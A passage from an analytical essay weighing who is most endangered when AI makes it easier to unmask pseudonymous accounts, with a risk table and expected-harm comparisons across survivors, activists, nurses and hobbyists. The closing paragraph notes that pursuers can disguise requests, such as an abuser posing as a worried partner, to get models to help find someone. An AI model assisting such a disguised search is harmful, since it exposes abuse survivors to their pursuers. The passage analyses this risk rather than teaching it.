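| Stalking survivor | 50% → 50% | 10% → 40% | 90 | 4.5 → 18 | 13.5 (4 times) |
| Nurse | 10% → 30% | 5% → 30% | 30 | 0.15 → 2.7 | 2.55 (18 times) |
| Hobbyist | 0.1% → 2% | 10% → 60% | 5 | 0.0005 → 0.06 | 0.06 (120 times) |

In the table, the activist remains in the most danger. The hobbyist's risk grows by the largest multiple, but it starts so close to zero that he still has little to fear. This weighs against the view that the main new risk falls on people who were safe only because they were not worth the effort of identifying. That view does have some support, since Lermen and colleagues observe that investigators used to concentrate on high-value targets.

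Adding up the harm across all users could favour this view. With these values, the added expected harm to one survivor equals that to about 230 hobbyists combined. Far more people have old hobby accounts than are survivors in hiding, although stalking is common, and surveys in England and Wales suggest that roughly 3% of adults experience it in a year. Whether hobbyists bear most of the total harm depends on how many survivors are hiding behind a pseudonym, and nobody seems to have counted them.

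In this example, the survivor's risk grows more than the activist's because her former partner was always willing to look for her but lacked the skill or money to succeed. A security service already had both, so it gains less. Those who argue that the new risk falls on people who are already persecuted are right about who suffers most when found, but they treat all persecutors as equally capable.

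That ranking depends on how often direct methods used to fail. If the government could previously identify only 30% of pseudonymous exiles and inference raised that to 80%, the activist's increase would be 36, far more than the survivor's. If it could already identify 90%, even a perfect new method would add only 7.2. Homeland Security has failed to get some names in the United States, where courts are independent, but much less is known about how often Iranian or Chinese authorities fail to identify an exile.

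On the available evidence, risk has probably risen most for people whose pursuers are determined but poorly equipped. They include many survivors of abuse, some LGBTQ people with hostile families, and employees whose managers would never have gone to court to identify them. They cannot count on AI models to refuse to help their pursuers. Hall warns that people with bad intentions will probably disguise their requests better than the tests did. A former partner, for example, can easily say he is worried about the woman he is trying to find.
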